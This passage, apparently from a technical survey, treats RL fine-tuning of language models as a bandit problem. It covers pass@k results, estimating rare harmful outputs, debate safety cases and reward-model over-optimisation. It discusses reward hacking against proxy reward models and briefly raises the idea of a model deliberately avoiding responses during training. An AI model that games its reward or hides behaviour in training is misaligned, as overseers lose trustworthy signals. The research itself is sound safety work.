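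Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success, because when the researchers read its solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

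They also tried a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The theory gives no reason to expect protection from such a weak penalty, because it preserves only a fraction e^(−η) of each response's original probability, and that fraction is practically zero at η = 1,000.

Two smaller results fit the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level word problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 when it was sampled 64 times on each problem. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a model with 14 billion parameters raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

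Part of the explanation is the same as for the combination lock. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe how it applies to GRPO, a widely used training method. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. With 16 answers per group and a success probability of 0.1%, this happens in 98.4% of groups.

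Pass@1 is the relevant measure for a user who receives one answer, so this kind of training reduces regret in the short run. The fall in pass@k can hinder later learning, because solutions that have become rarer are harder to find again. The same narrowing might also make some harmful responses rarer, but these studies measured only correct answers.

### Training that finds new solutions

Other experiments have taught models to solve problems that the base model failed on every attempt. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a family of programming puzzles with a new syntax, so that no model could have seen solutions before. Their 4-billion-parameter base model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. It made no progress when training rewarded only fully correct programs.

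The researchers then began with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. This helped for about 100 training steps and then stalled, with well under 1% of programs passing every test. They then rewarded only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before jumping to nearly 100%.

Each step used 768 programs, so the model wrote about 346,000 before the jump, almost all of them wrong. That is acceptable in a test environment, but with real users every failure would count towards regret. The method also depends on partial credit, which a combination lock does not give. In separate experiments with programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar tasks and new combinations of separately learned skills, but did poorly on tasks that needed a different kind of solution.

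*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) shows that if a solution has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, the model needs about p^(−n) attempts to earn its first reward. With 100 steps and p = 0.9, that is about 38,000 attempts. If the training program reveals all but the last step of a known solution, the model needs only about 1/p attempts.

Cai and colleagues also added outside information, using a teacher model. In each of three rounds, the teacher wrote solutions to 20 problems that the learner had solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. The learner imitated these solutions before its reinforcement learning continued. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

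Outside help isn't always necessary. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that look up documents learned to solve new problems from a right-or-wrong reward alone, and adding a bonus for unusual searches gave a smaller gain. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* reports that, in mathematics, a bonus for responses with unfamiliar internal representations removed the loss of pass@k at large k. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that how much the base model limits training depends on the model, the task and the length of training.

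The pass@k experiments used small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results do not establish a limit for current systems. By late 2026, the leading AI systems were proving mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Those proofs do not show how much reinforcement learning adds to a base model, because measuring that would require sampling the base model many times on the same problems. They also provide little evidence about regret, which counts failed attempts, because a system may fail thousands of times before it finds a proof.

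### One prompt and one sample per round

In *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that almost exactly matches the bandit problem in the theory. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single math problem. In each round, the model wrote one answer and received a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise.

On one problem, a model's success rate rose from about 10% to 100% in around 200 rounds, so it gave fewer than 200 wrong answers. Problems that the models initially solved less than 5% of the time took about 400 rounds. Answers could be up to 1,024 tokens long, but the huge number of possible answers did not slow learning, because the models already gave a correct one occasionally.

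Training on one problem also changed the answers to others. After 200 rounds on a moderately hard problem, one model's accuracy on a large test set rose from about 2% to about 40%. After training on a very hard problem, test accuracy first rose and then usually collapsed below its starting level. A learner can therefore eliminate its regret on one prompt while increasing it on thousands of others.

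In a further test, the researchers changed the rewards from 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one to 0 and −1. Regret is the same under both scales, but with penalties the models never learned to solve the problem. A likely reason is that, as on the combination lock, a penalty only moves probability from the sampled answer to the others, including other wrong ones. The same problem could arise when the only feedback is reports of harm.

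### How a harmful response stops being rare

The expected harm T × p × ρ stays small only while p stays small. A change in the prompts can raise p even if the model stays the same.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five models trained to refuse dangerous requests. They used 313 harmful requests with no tricks to get around the refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, at least one response was harmful for 74% of the requests. Another AI model judged the responses, and its errors could inflate the second figure. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 on average, it would flag at least one for 63% of requests even if every response were harmless.

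The researchers then had an AI model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer with probability 1.3 × 10^−7 under the original wording and 0.28 under the worst rewording. Over a million such prompts, the expected number of harmful answers would rise from 0.13 to 280,000.

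The lower estimate is hard to check, because 10,000 samples without a harmful answer rule out only probabilities above about 3 × 10^−4. Even if the original probability were that high, the rewording would have raised it about 900-fold.

Further training can also raise p. Hu and colleagues rewarded correct answers, but the update works the same way if a scoring error rewards a harmful one. A response can also become more likely without being sampled, because training on similar responses changes the same weights. If p rises from 10^−6 to 10^−3 halfway through a million rounds, the expected total number of harmful responses is about 500 instead of 1.

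A strong KL penalty can limit this growth, but a penalty weight of 0.01 allows growth by a factor of up to e^100, which is effectively unlimited. Continued retraining can lower p again after the usual delay if the harm shows up in the scores.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Developers would like to know p before release. If none of n sampled responses is harmful, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. With n = 10,000 and a billion similar prompts a day, this bound still allows up to about 300,000 harmful responses a day. To lower the limit to three a day, they would need a billion harmless samples.

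Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare harmful responses with fewer samples. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, sample from that version, and weight each harmful response by how much less likely it is under the original model. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful response 10% of the time and the original gives the same response with probability 10^−4. Each occurrence then counts as 0.001. The response would appear about 50 times in 500 samples, so the estimate would be about 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 10^−4, which is correct. Sampling the original model 500 times would miss the response entirely 95% of the time.

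On the paper's benchmarks, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That comparison excluded requests whose ordinary samples included no harmful response, so it did not test the smallest estimates. The method can also miss kinds of harm that the unsafe version seldom produces.

That problem is more serious for some behaviours than for others. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such modified models produce the same rare responses as the original. They sampled a billion responses from a small model and picked out rare behaviours, such as swearing or switching language, with probabilities from 10^−5 to 10^−1. No method reproduced the original's rare responses faithfully with little compute. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little compute, but the results differed greatly from the rare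 responses the model gives unprompted. Shifting the activations worked for only some behaviours. Fine-tuning on real examples became competitive only after about a million model runs, most of which were used to find the examples.

Another approach forecasts from a small set of prompts to a large one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of a harmful response to each test prompt and measure how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. They assume that its negative logarithm shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. If the largest probability is 10^−6 among 100 prompts and 10^−4 among 1,000, the negative logarithm (base 10) has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast for the largest probability is then about 0.002 among 10,000 prompts and 0.017 among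 100,000.

In extrapolations from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for requests about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tests of the largest probability for such requests, the average error corresponded to a factor of about 50, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and the rewording experiment shows how much can go wrong if they don't.

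For still smaller probabilities, researchers have so far used very small models and asked the simpler question of how often a random prompt makes one particular token the model's top choice. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) introduced this test, in which importance sampling over prompts had the lowest average errors. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the test first corrected every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which developers would not have.

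Without that correction, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, with true probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. A second method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activations, never returned zero but tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into more common stages, so an event with probability 10^−6 could become six stages that each have probability 0.1. This method's estimates were less biased but more scattered, and some were far too low. An overestimate is the safer error for limiting harm, because an estimate of zero would suggest that no precautions are necessary.

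### Exploration guarantees in the debate-based safety case

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute depends on training that does not miss important responses. It is a structured argument that an AI agent is safe to use for research inside an AI company. Developers would train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct and a simulated human judge decides which one to reward.

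The argument requires training to come close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. Buhl and colleagues argue that the agent's answers would then be wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.

Training could fall short if it almost never samples an important response. Suppose that a false answer has only one convincing rebuttal, and that the opposing debater gives it once in 10^9 attempts. The false answer then wins almost every debate, so training makes it more likely, and the agent gives it often in use. If this happened on 1% of questions, the agent would give 10,000 wrong answers per million questions.

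Training scores alone would not reveal the problem, because they level off both when the debaters play as well as possible and when neither ever samples a better argument, just as a learner's score stays flat on a combination lock. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models are not missing high reward from strategies they haven't tried. In terms of regret, the evidence must show that a debater's average regret against its best possible policy is small, which doesn't require training to have tried every response. Theorems on active exploration provide something similar, but only under assumptions that would be hard to check for debates between language models.

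Another worry is that a capable model might itself avoid certain responses during training, in which case their rarity would not be due to chance.

Buhl and colleagues say they don't currently know how to obtain robust exploration guarantees, and call this "a major gap" in their argument. They are also unsure whether gradient descent could find the equilibrium in realistic time. Their evidence on that comes from much simpler games, whose strategies fit in a table.

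Even with a guarantee, some errors would remain, and the safety case assumes that each could do as much damage as the agent's situation allows. If the agent takes 10,000 actions before its isolated data centre is reset, an error rate of 0.1% means about ten bad actions. The safety case then works only if an unacceptable outcome would take clearly more bad actions than that.

An exploration guarantee also presupposes accurate scores. If the judge rewards some false answers, a more thorough search will find more of them.

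## Reward models as substitutes for full information

A reward model trained on a sample of human ratings can score any response, including responses nobody has rated. It replaces the human rating of each response, with some error, but the learner still has to search for good responses. A reward model therefore does not turn bandit feedback into full-information feedback, for which the regret bound grows only like √(ln K).

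### What a reward model supplies

A reward model could calculate the harm of any one response, but Hedge would still need the harm of all 10^2349 responses in every round. Training therefore still relies on samples, as InstructGPT's did. Learning from the score of one sampled response is bandit feedback, whether the score comes from a person or a network. On the combination lock, even a perfect reward model gives 0 to every wrong combination, so the learner needs as many attempts as before, unless the model also scores individual steps. But the failed attempts harm no user, because they happen on the developers' computers.

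The gain is much larger with a short list of options. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate policies and a million prompts, a learner that sees the harm of one policy's response per round has a regret bound of about 118,000. With a reward model, all 1,000 policies can answer each prompt in private, and the learner can run Hedge on the predicted scores. The bound falls to about 1,900, though this requires generating 1,000 responses for each one that a user receives. The new bound applies to regret in predicted harm, however, and the predictions may be wrong.

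### From prediction errors to regret

Let r(π) be the average true reward of a policy π on a prompt, and r̂(π) its average predicted reward. For a comparator π* and the learner's policy π, adding and subtracting the predictions gives

r(π*) − r(π) = [r(π*) − r̂(π*)] + [r̂(π) − r(π)] + [r̂(π*) − r̂(π)].

Regret is thus the sum of three terms: how much the reward model underestimates the comparator, how much it overestimates the learner's policy, and the optimisation gap, which is the predicted reward that the learner misses by searching imperfectly. In the example with 1,000 policies, the optimisation gap totals at most 1,900. If the two errors average 0.01 each per round, they add 20,000 over a million rounds, so even a fairly accurate reward model contributes far more regret than the search.

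Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on responses from the reference model. Let MSE be the mean squared error there. To find the error under another policy π, weight each response by its density ratio, w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average error under π = E_ref[w · |r̂ − r|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²] × MSE).

The quantity E_ref[w²] equals the average of w over the policy's own responses, so it is the average density ratio of π. It never exceeds the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio. Writing A* and A for the average density ratios of the comparator and the learner's policy,

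regret per round ≤ √(A* × MSE) + √(A × MSE) + optimisation gap.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses an inequality of this kind to analyse best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest predicted reward. Selection makes no response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference model, so A is at most n.

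Suppose the MSE is 0.01, so the root-mean-square error is 0.1. The second column of the table gives the bound on the overestimate, √(n × 0.01). The last column gives the results for one reward model with this MSE, which is exactly right about 99% of the reference model's responses and gives a perfect score only to the other 1%, which have harm 1.

| Number of samples n | Bound on the overestimate | Chance that best-of-n picks a harmful response |
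|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 16 | 0.4 | 15% |
| 100 | 1 (vacuous) | 63% |

The bound is somewhat loose. When no two responses have the same score, the average density ratio is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. Using this ratio lowers the bound at n = 100 to 0.71, and the bound becomes vacuous at about 200 samples. Even so, the example shows that heavy selection can turn a rare flaw in the reward model into the learner's usual behaviour.

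Using a small n does not solve the problem if good responses are rare. Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most of order exp(−n/C) + √(n × MSE) for rewards between 0 and 1, where C is the comparator's coverage coefficient. If the reference model gives a harmless response 1% of the time, C is 100, and it takes about 460 samples to reduce the first term to 0.01. Keeping the second term below 0.1 then requires an MSE of about 0.00002, which means the reward model's predictions can typically be off by no more than about 0.005.

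### Over-optimisation in experiments

Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when selecting harder for predicted reward lowers the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human ratings by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

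The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Under best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a similar curve, d(α − β ln d).

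Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

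Later reward models differ widely in how much selection they allow before the chosen answers get worse. Huang and colleagues used four of them to pick the best of 8,192 answers that the small model Phi-3-Mini gave to school-level word problems. Accuracy was 5.6% lower than with a single answer when the weakest reward model (1.4 billion parameters) made the selection, and 13.1% higher when the strongest (7 billion) did. The true reward was whether the answer was correct, so the result doesn't depend on a gold model.

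*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) ran a larger version of the gold-model experiment to measure how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It tested best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. The peak gain in gold score grew like √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. In the main experiment this form explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57% for growth proportional to M. Growth like ln M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, but fitted the two larger ones significantly worse. Results were similar when the optimum of the KL-penalised objective replaced best-of-n, and when a third of the labels disagreed with the gold model's ranking.

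A simple model explains the slow growth. Suppose that the true rewards of different responses are unrelated and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons then provide information about at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M random draws from a bell curve lies only about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the average. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain of any policy with a KL divergence of at most D nats is at most

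σ√(2 min{D, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Doubling the part of this limit that comes from the data takes roughly the fourth power of M, for example 10^12 comparisons in place of 1,000. The formula also suggests that the divergence D should grow only with the logarithm of M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify 2.3 more nats, or about ten times as many samples in best-of-n.

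The formula fits real reward models surprisingly well, given that they generalise between similar responses. The results are a somewhat optimistic guide to limiting harm, because the researchers used the gold model to locate each peak. Developers who have only the proxy see its score keep rising and can't tell when they have passed the peak.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

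Suppose the reward model overestimates a response by more than x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Errors above 10,000 then have a probability of 10^−12 under the reference model. A policy that raises this probability to 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before increases its average predicted reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a million to 0.00001 gives the same increase with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. Some policy of this kind therefore scores very well on predicted reward minus the KL penalty, whatever the penalty's weight, although its true reward hardly changes.

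When harm lies between 0 and 1, this failure mainly prevents improvement rather than causing a disaster. A policy that changes one response in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to the average harm, so it remains about as harmful as the reference model. The danger is greater outside the low-stakes setting, because the policy selects those few responses for their extreme scores, and one of them might do great damage. Clipping the predicted reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but this can be a mistake when the true stakes vary that much, as with financial gains and losses.

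The same paper also has a result in favour of the penalty. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, although one model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrates. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse errors.

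Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall with reward models of this general kind, so light tails are not enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that errors depend on quality, and gives an example in which true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores responses with quality above 1 or below −1 exactly right, but its errors on the mediocre responses in between have a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But a score above 6 is about a million times as likely to come from a mediocre response as from one with quality above 1, so a learner that selects for very high scores gets mediocre responses.

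### Chi-squared penalties and pessimism

The error bound above contains the average density ratio, while KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, which grows much more slowly than the ratio itself. If a policy raises the probability of one response from 10^−9 to 1%, its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but its average density ratio is about 100,000. The chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio minus 1, so penalizing it controls the average ratio in the bound.

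With a weight β on half the chi-squared divergence, the best policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max{0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β},

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as before. At β = 0.1 this limit is 11, compared with 22,026 for a KL penalty of the same weight. The formula also gives responses with a predicted reward below λ a probability of zero, whereas the KL-regularized optimum always keeps some of the reference model's harmful responses. But if a good response is very rare under the reference model, making it 11 times as likely will not help much.

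*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds the chi-squared penalty into DPO by changing one line of its training objective. The paper describes the result as pessimistic, the opposite of OFUL's optimism. A pessimistic learner scores each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data, so it avoids responses that the data cover poorly. Its guarantee requires only that the data cover the comparator well, while a learner that simply maximises predicted reward needs data that cover every candidate policy. The paper also shows that a simpler method, reversing the sign of the exploration term that XPO adds to DPO, can fail because its guarantee requires a convexity property that language models lack.

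Best-of-n can be made pessimistic too. Huang and colleagues propose drawing n responses, using their scores to estimate λ, and accepting a response with a probability proportional to its weight in the formula. With the best β, this method's regret is of order √(A* × MSE), and drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee. For an MSE of 0.0001 and a comparator close to the reference model, that is about 0.01 per response, ignoring constants. In the worst case, ordinary best-of-n has a regret of about 0.05, even with the best choice of n.

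In the test on word problems, the pessimistic method turned the weakest reward model's loss of 5.6% into a gain of 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, it did slightly worse than best-of-n, though the difference was within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because it used the best β for that method but a fixed n of 8,192 for best-of-n.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for every method that uses only a reward model's scores, regret can be as high as a quarter of √(A* × MSE), where A* is the comparator's average density ratio and MSE is the reward model's mean squared error. With an A* of 100 and an MSE of 0.01, this is 0.25 per response, or 250,000 over a million responses.

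### The case for keeping the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. This suggests that the penalty does not improve the search, though they warned that the result might depend on their training settings. Defenders of the penalty reply that it works well when combined with pessimism.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse a learner with a fixed set of scored responses. It subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each response's average score, then applies the usual exponential reweighting. With 16 possible responses to a prompt and an allowed failure probability of 1%, a response that averages 0.7 over 10,000 ratings has a penalised score of 0.64. One that averages 0.9 over four ratings has a penalised score of −1.9,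 so the learner will rarely give it.

With n ratings of K responses to a single prompt, and an optimal policy with coverage coefficient C, a pessimistic algorithm falls short of the optimum of the penalised objective by order ηKC/n when the penalty is strong. No algorithm can do much better. The best known bound without pessimism is larger by a factor of e^η. With K = 16, C = 10, η = 5 and n = 100,000, the pessimistic rate is 0.008. The factor K still makes the result useless for free text unless a reward class lets ratings of one response help estimate the rewards of others.

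This doesn't contradict the finding that KL penalties are too weak, because Ji and colleagues bound the shortfall in the penalised objective, while the critics bound ordinary regret. Ji and colleagues' learner also has a separate defence against uncertain scores, whereas the critics study the KL penalty alone.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result for the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref, π), which penalises a policy for dropping responses that the reference model gives. This penalty is poorly suited to removing harm because the paper's formula for the optimum implies that, for rewards between 0 and 1, every response keeps at least 1/(1 + η) of its original probability. At η = 10, at least 9% of the reference model's harm remains, compared with a minimum of 0.005%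 under the usual penalty.

### Fresh ratings on current responses

Developers can also improve the reward model on the current policy's responses. Suppose raters score these responses, and the developers retrain the reward model until its MSE on them is 0.01. The density ratio is then 1, so the overestimate of that policy is at most 0.1, even if the bound based on the reference model was vacuous. If the next update at most doubles the probability of any response, the bound rises only to 0.14.

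This process corrects overestimates quickly, because a learner that exploits a flaw shows raters many examples of it. In the best-of-100 example, 63% of the responses were harmful, so even ten ratings would almost certainly reveal the problem. Users still receive harmful responses until the reward model is corrected. If a reward model has 100 separate flaws, the policy exploits them one after another, and each correction takes 1,000 responses, users can receive up to 100,000 harmful responses in total.

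Underestimates are harder to correct than overestimates, because rating the current policy's samples explores only passively. If the reward model wrongly gives the comparator's responses low scores, the policy seldom produces them, so raters seldom see them.

With good coverage, they can save a great deal of data. In their 2024 analysis of the KL penalty, Zhao and colleagues study a learner that first collects ratings on the reference model's responses and then on those of an improved policy. Let D² measure how much larger an error on any single response can be than the mean squared error on the reference model's responses. To come within ε of the penalised optimum, the learner needs on the order of

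max(η²D², η/ε) × ln N

ratings for N candidate reward functions. A learner that uses only the reference model's responses has a bound of order ηD²/ε × ln N. With η = 1, D² = 100 and ε = 0.001, the factors in front of ln N are 1,000 and 100,000. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* also credits online feedback with reducing over-optimisation, but notes that collecting it is too costly in many settings.

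### Errors that persist

More ratings reduce the errors that come from too little data, but they can't fix a reward model that is unable to represent the true reward. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the reference model gives them equally often, and every function in the reward class scores them the same. With unlimited data, the reward model predicts 0.5 for both. The policy therefore never changes, and its ordinary regret is 0.1 per round, or 100,000 over a million rounds. Its regularized regret at η = 1 is 0.005 per round, so the total also grows in proportion to T.

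Hong and colleagues prove a general bound for an optimistic learner that receives a fresh score every round. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best function in the class. The regularized regret is then at most of order

η × [dimension × ln(NT/δ) + Tζ²].

The first term is the logarithmic regret of a learner whose class contains the true reward, and the second is the regret due to misspecification. If η = 10 and ζ = 0.1, the second term allows 0.1 units of regret per round indefinitely. Because the error is squared, small errors add little regret, as elsewhere under a KL penalty, but they can add more when the penalty is weaker.

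Converting this to ordinary regret again adds D/η per round for a comparator D nats from the reference model, so over a long run the bound approaches about ηζ² + D/η per round. This is smallest at η = √D/ζ, where it equals 2ζ√D. For a comparator at 10 nats and a worst error of 0.01, the bound is 0.063 per round, or 63 million units of harm a day for a service with a billion daily prompts. As with misspecified linear rewards, only a better reward class can lower this limit.

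The learner also has to know ζ to set its uncertainty bonus. Hong and colleagues suggest running several copies of the learner with different guesses for ζ and selecting among them, which adds some regret. Their theorem requires prompts to come from one fixed distribution and does not cover heavy-tailed errors.

It also assumes that the scores are correct on average. If raters consistently overrate convincing but false answers by 0.1, training on more of their ratings only makes the reward model better at predicting the inflated scores. Its error on new ratings from the same people can fall to zero while the policy gives a false answer to every prompt where the extra 0.1 puts a false answer ahead of a correct one.

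## Scores for individual steps

A single score for a response of 500 tokens doesn't show which part of the text earned it. If raters score each part separately, the learner gets far more information from the same response. If the total harm is also the sum of the harms from each part, the regret bound no longer includes K, the number of possible responses.

### One score for each part

In a combinatorial bandit, every action consists of several parts, and its harm is the sum of the parts' harms. *Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2017) studies a version that resembles a text, in which the learner fills each of L positions with one of V options. With ordinary bandit feedback, the learner sees only the total harm. With semi-bandit feedback, it sees the harm of each part it chose, but not of the parts it didn't choose.

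If the harms at different positions add up, the learner has to estimate L × V numbers, one for each token at each position, instead of V^L, one for each response. For 500 positions and 50,000 tokens, that is 25 million numbers instead of 10^2349. With semi-bandit feedback and a single repeated prompt, the learner can run a separate copy of EXP3 at each position. If the harm of a response is the average over its positions, total regret is at most √(2VT ln V), the same bound as for a one-token response.

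The table compares the rates on this scale. The first two come from Cohen and colleagues and are given without constants and logarithms. The last is the bound for Hedge at every position.

| What the learner sees | Regret | Rounds until it is below the worst case | Regret over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One total score | L√(VT) | 12.5 billion | vacuous |
| A score for each chosen token | √(VT) | 50,000 | about 224,000 |
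| Scores for all tokens at all positions | √(T ln V / 2) | about 5 | about 2,300 |

Seeing only a total score increases regret by an extra factor of L because of noise. In the hard case that Cohen and colleagues construct, the environment adds the same random amount to every token's harm in a round, as a rater in a bad mood might mark everything down. The total includes this noise 500 times, so the effect of swapping one token for a better one, which changes only one term, is hard to detect. The result refuted a conjecture that the extra factor was only √L.

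Wen (2025), in *Adversarial Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Graph Feedback*, studies feedback between semi-bandit and full-information, where scoring one option also reveals the scores of related ones. Suppose the 50,000 tokens at each position fell into 100 groups, and scoring one token revealed the scores of its whole group. Wen's rate would then give a regret of about 11,000 over a million rounds instead of 224,000.

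### The combination lock with marked symbols

Under pass/fail feedback, opening the combination lock takes on the order of K attempts. Opening it is much easier if somebody marks each symbol right or wrong. The learner keeps the right symbols and replaces each wrong one with a symbol it hasn't yet tried in that position. It searches all positions at once, so it fails at most V − 1 times. The maximum is 9 failures for a three-digit bicycle lock and 49,999 for a 500-token response.

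Weaker marks also greatly reduce the number of failures. If the learner sees only how many symbols are right, it can change one position at a time and fail at most L(V − 1) times, or about 25 million. If the marks stop at the first wrong symbol, the learner must solve the positions in order. The same limit applies, and the average is about 12.5 million failures.

### Additivity and real text

In an answer about mixing two cleaning products, the word "safe" may be dangerous after "is" and helpful after "not". An additive model has only one number for "safe" at a given position, so it can't represent both cases. If a token's harm depends on the token before it, each part is a pair of tokens, and the number of parts rises from 25 million to about 1.25 trillion. If the harm depends on the two preceding tokens, there are about 6 × 10^16 parts. If it depends on everything written so far, the number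 is again about V^L.

In addition, raters usually score sentences or steps of an argument, not single tokens. A step of 50 tokens has about 10^235 possible wordings. For a response of ten such steps, V is therefore about 10^235, and the semi-bandit rate √(VT) is vacuous for any realistic number of rounds. As with scores for complete responses, a useful bound requires assumptions about how the scores of similar steps are related.

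Marks that stop at the first error are less demanding because they don't require additivity. They only have to show whether the response so far can still lead to a good ending. The learner fails at most L(V − 1) times, even if the right token at each position depends on all the earlier ones. To give such marks reliably, however, a judge must know a lot about how the response could continue.

### Choosing one token at a time

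*Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (Shin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that commits to each token in turn and receives a single score at the end. Without further structure, regret can be of order √(V^L · T) or T, whichever is smaller, even when every round has the same prompt. If we assume only that rewards are linear in a known embedding, that alone doesn't help, and worst-case regret is still of order T(1 − 1/2^(L−2)), because the first token may rule out every good ending without any sign that it has. OFUL's bound for linear rewards relies on searching all complete responses, which this learner does not do.

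Their solution is an assumption called "diminishing distance with more commons". Take two texts y and z of equal length, and add the same token τ to both. With u for the value of a text, the assumption is that

|u(y followed by τ) − u(z followed by τ)| ≤ |u(y) − u(z)|.

Adding the same later tokens to two texts can therefore shrink the difference in their value but never widen it. This makes it safe to choose greedily, by picking the token with the highest immediate value. If the learner's text is worth 0.02 less than the beginning of the best response, adding the best response's next token to both leaves the learner's text at most 0.02 behind. The greedy choice does at least as well.

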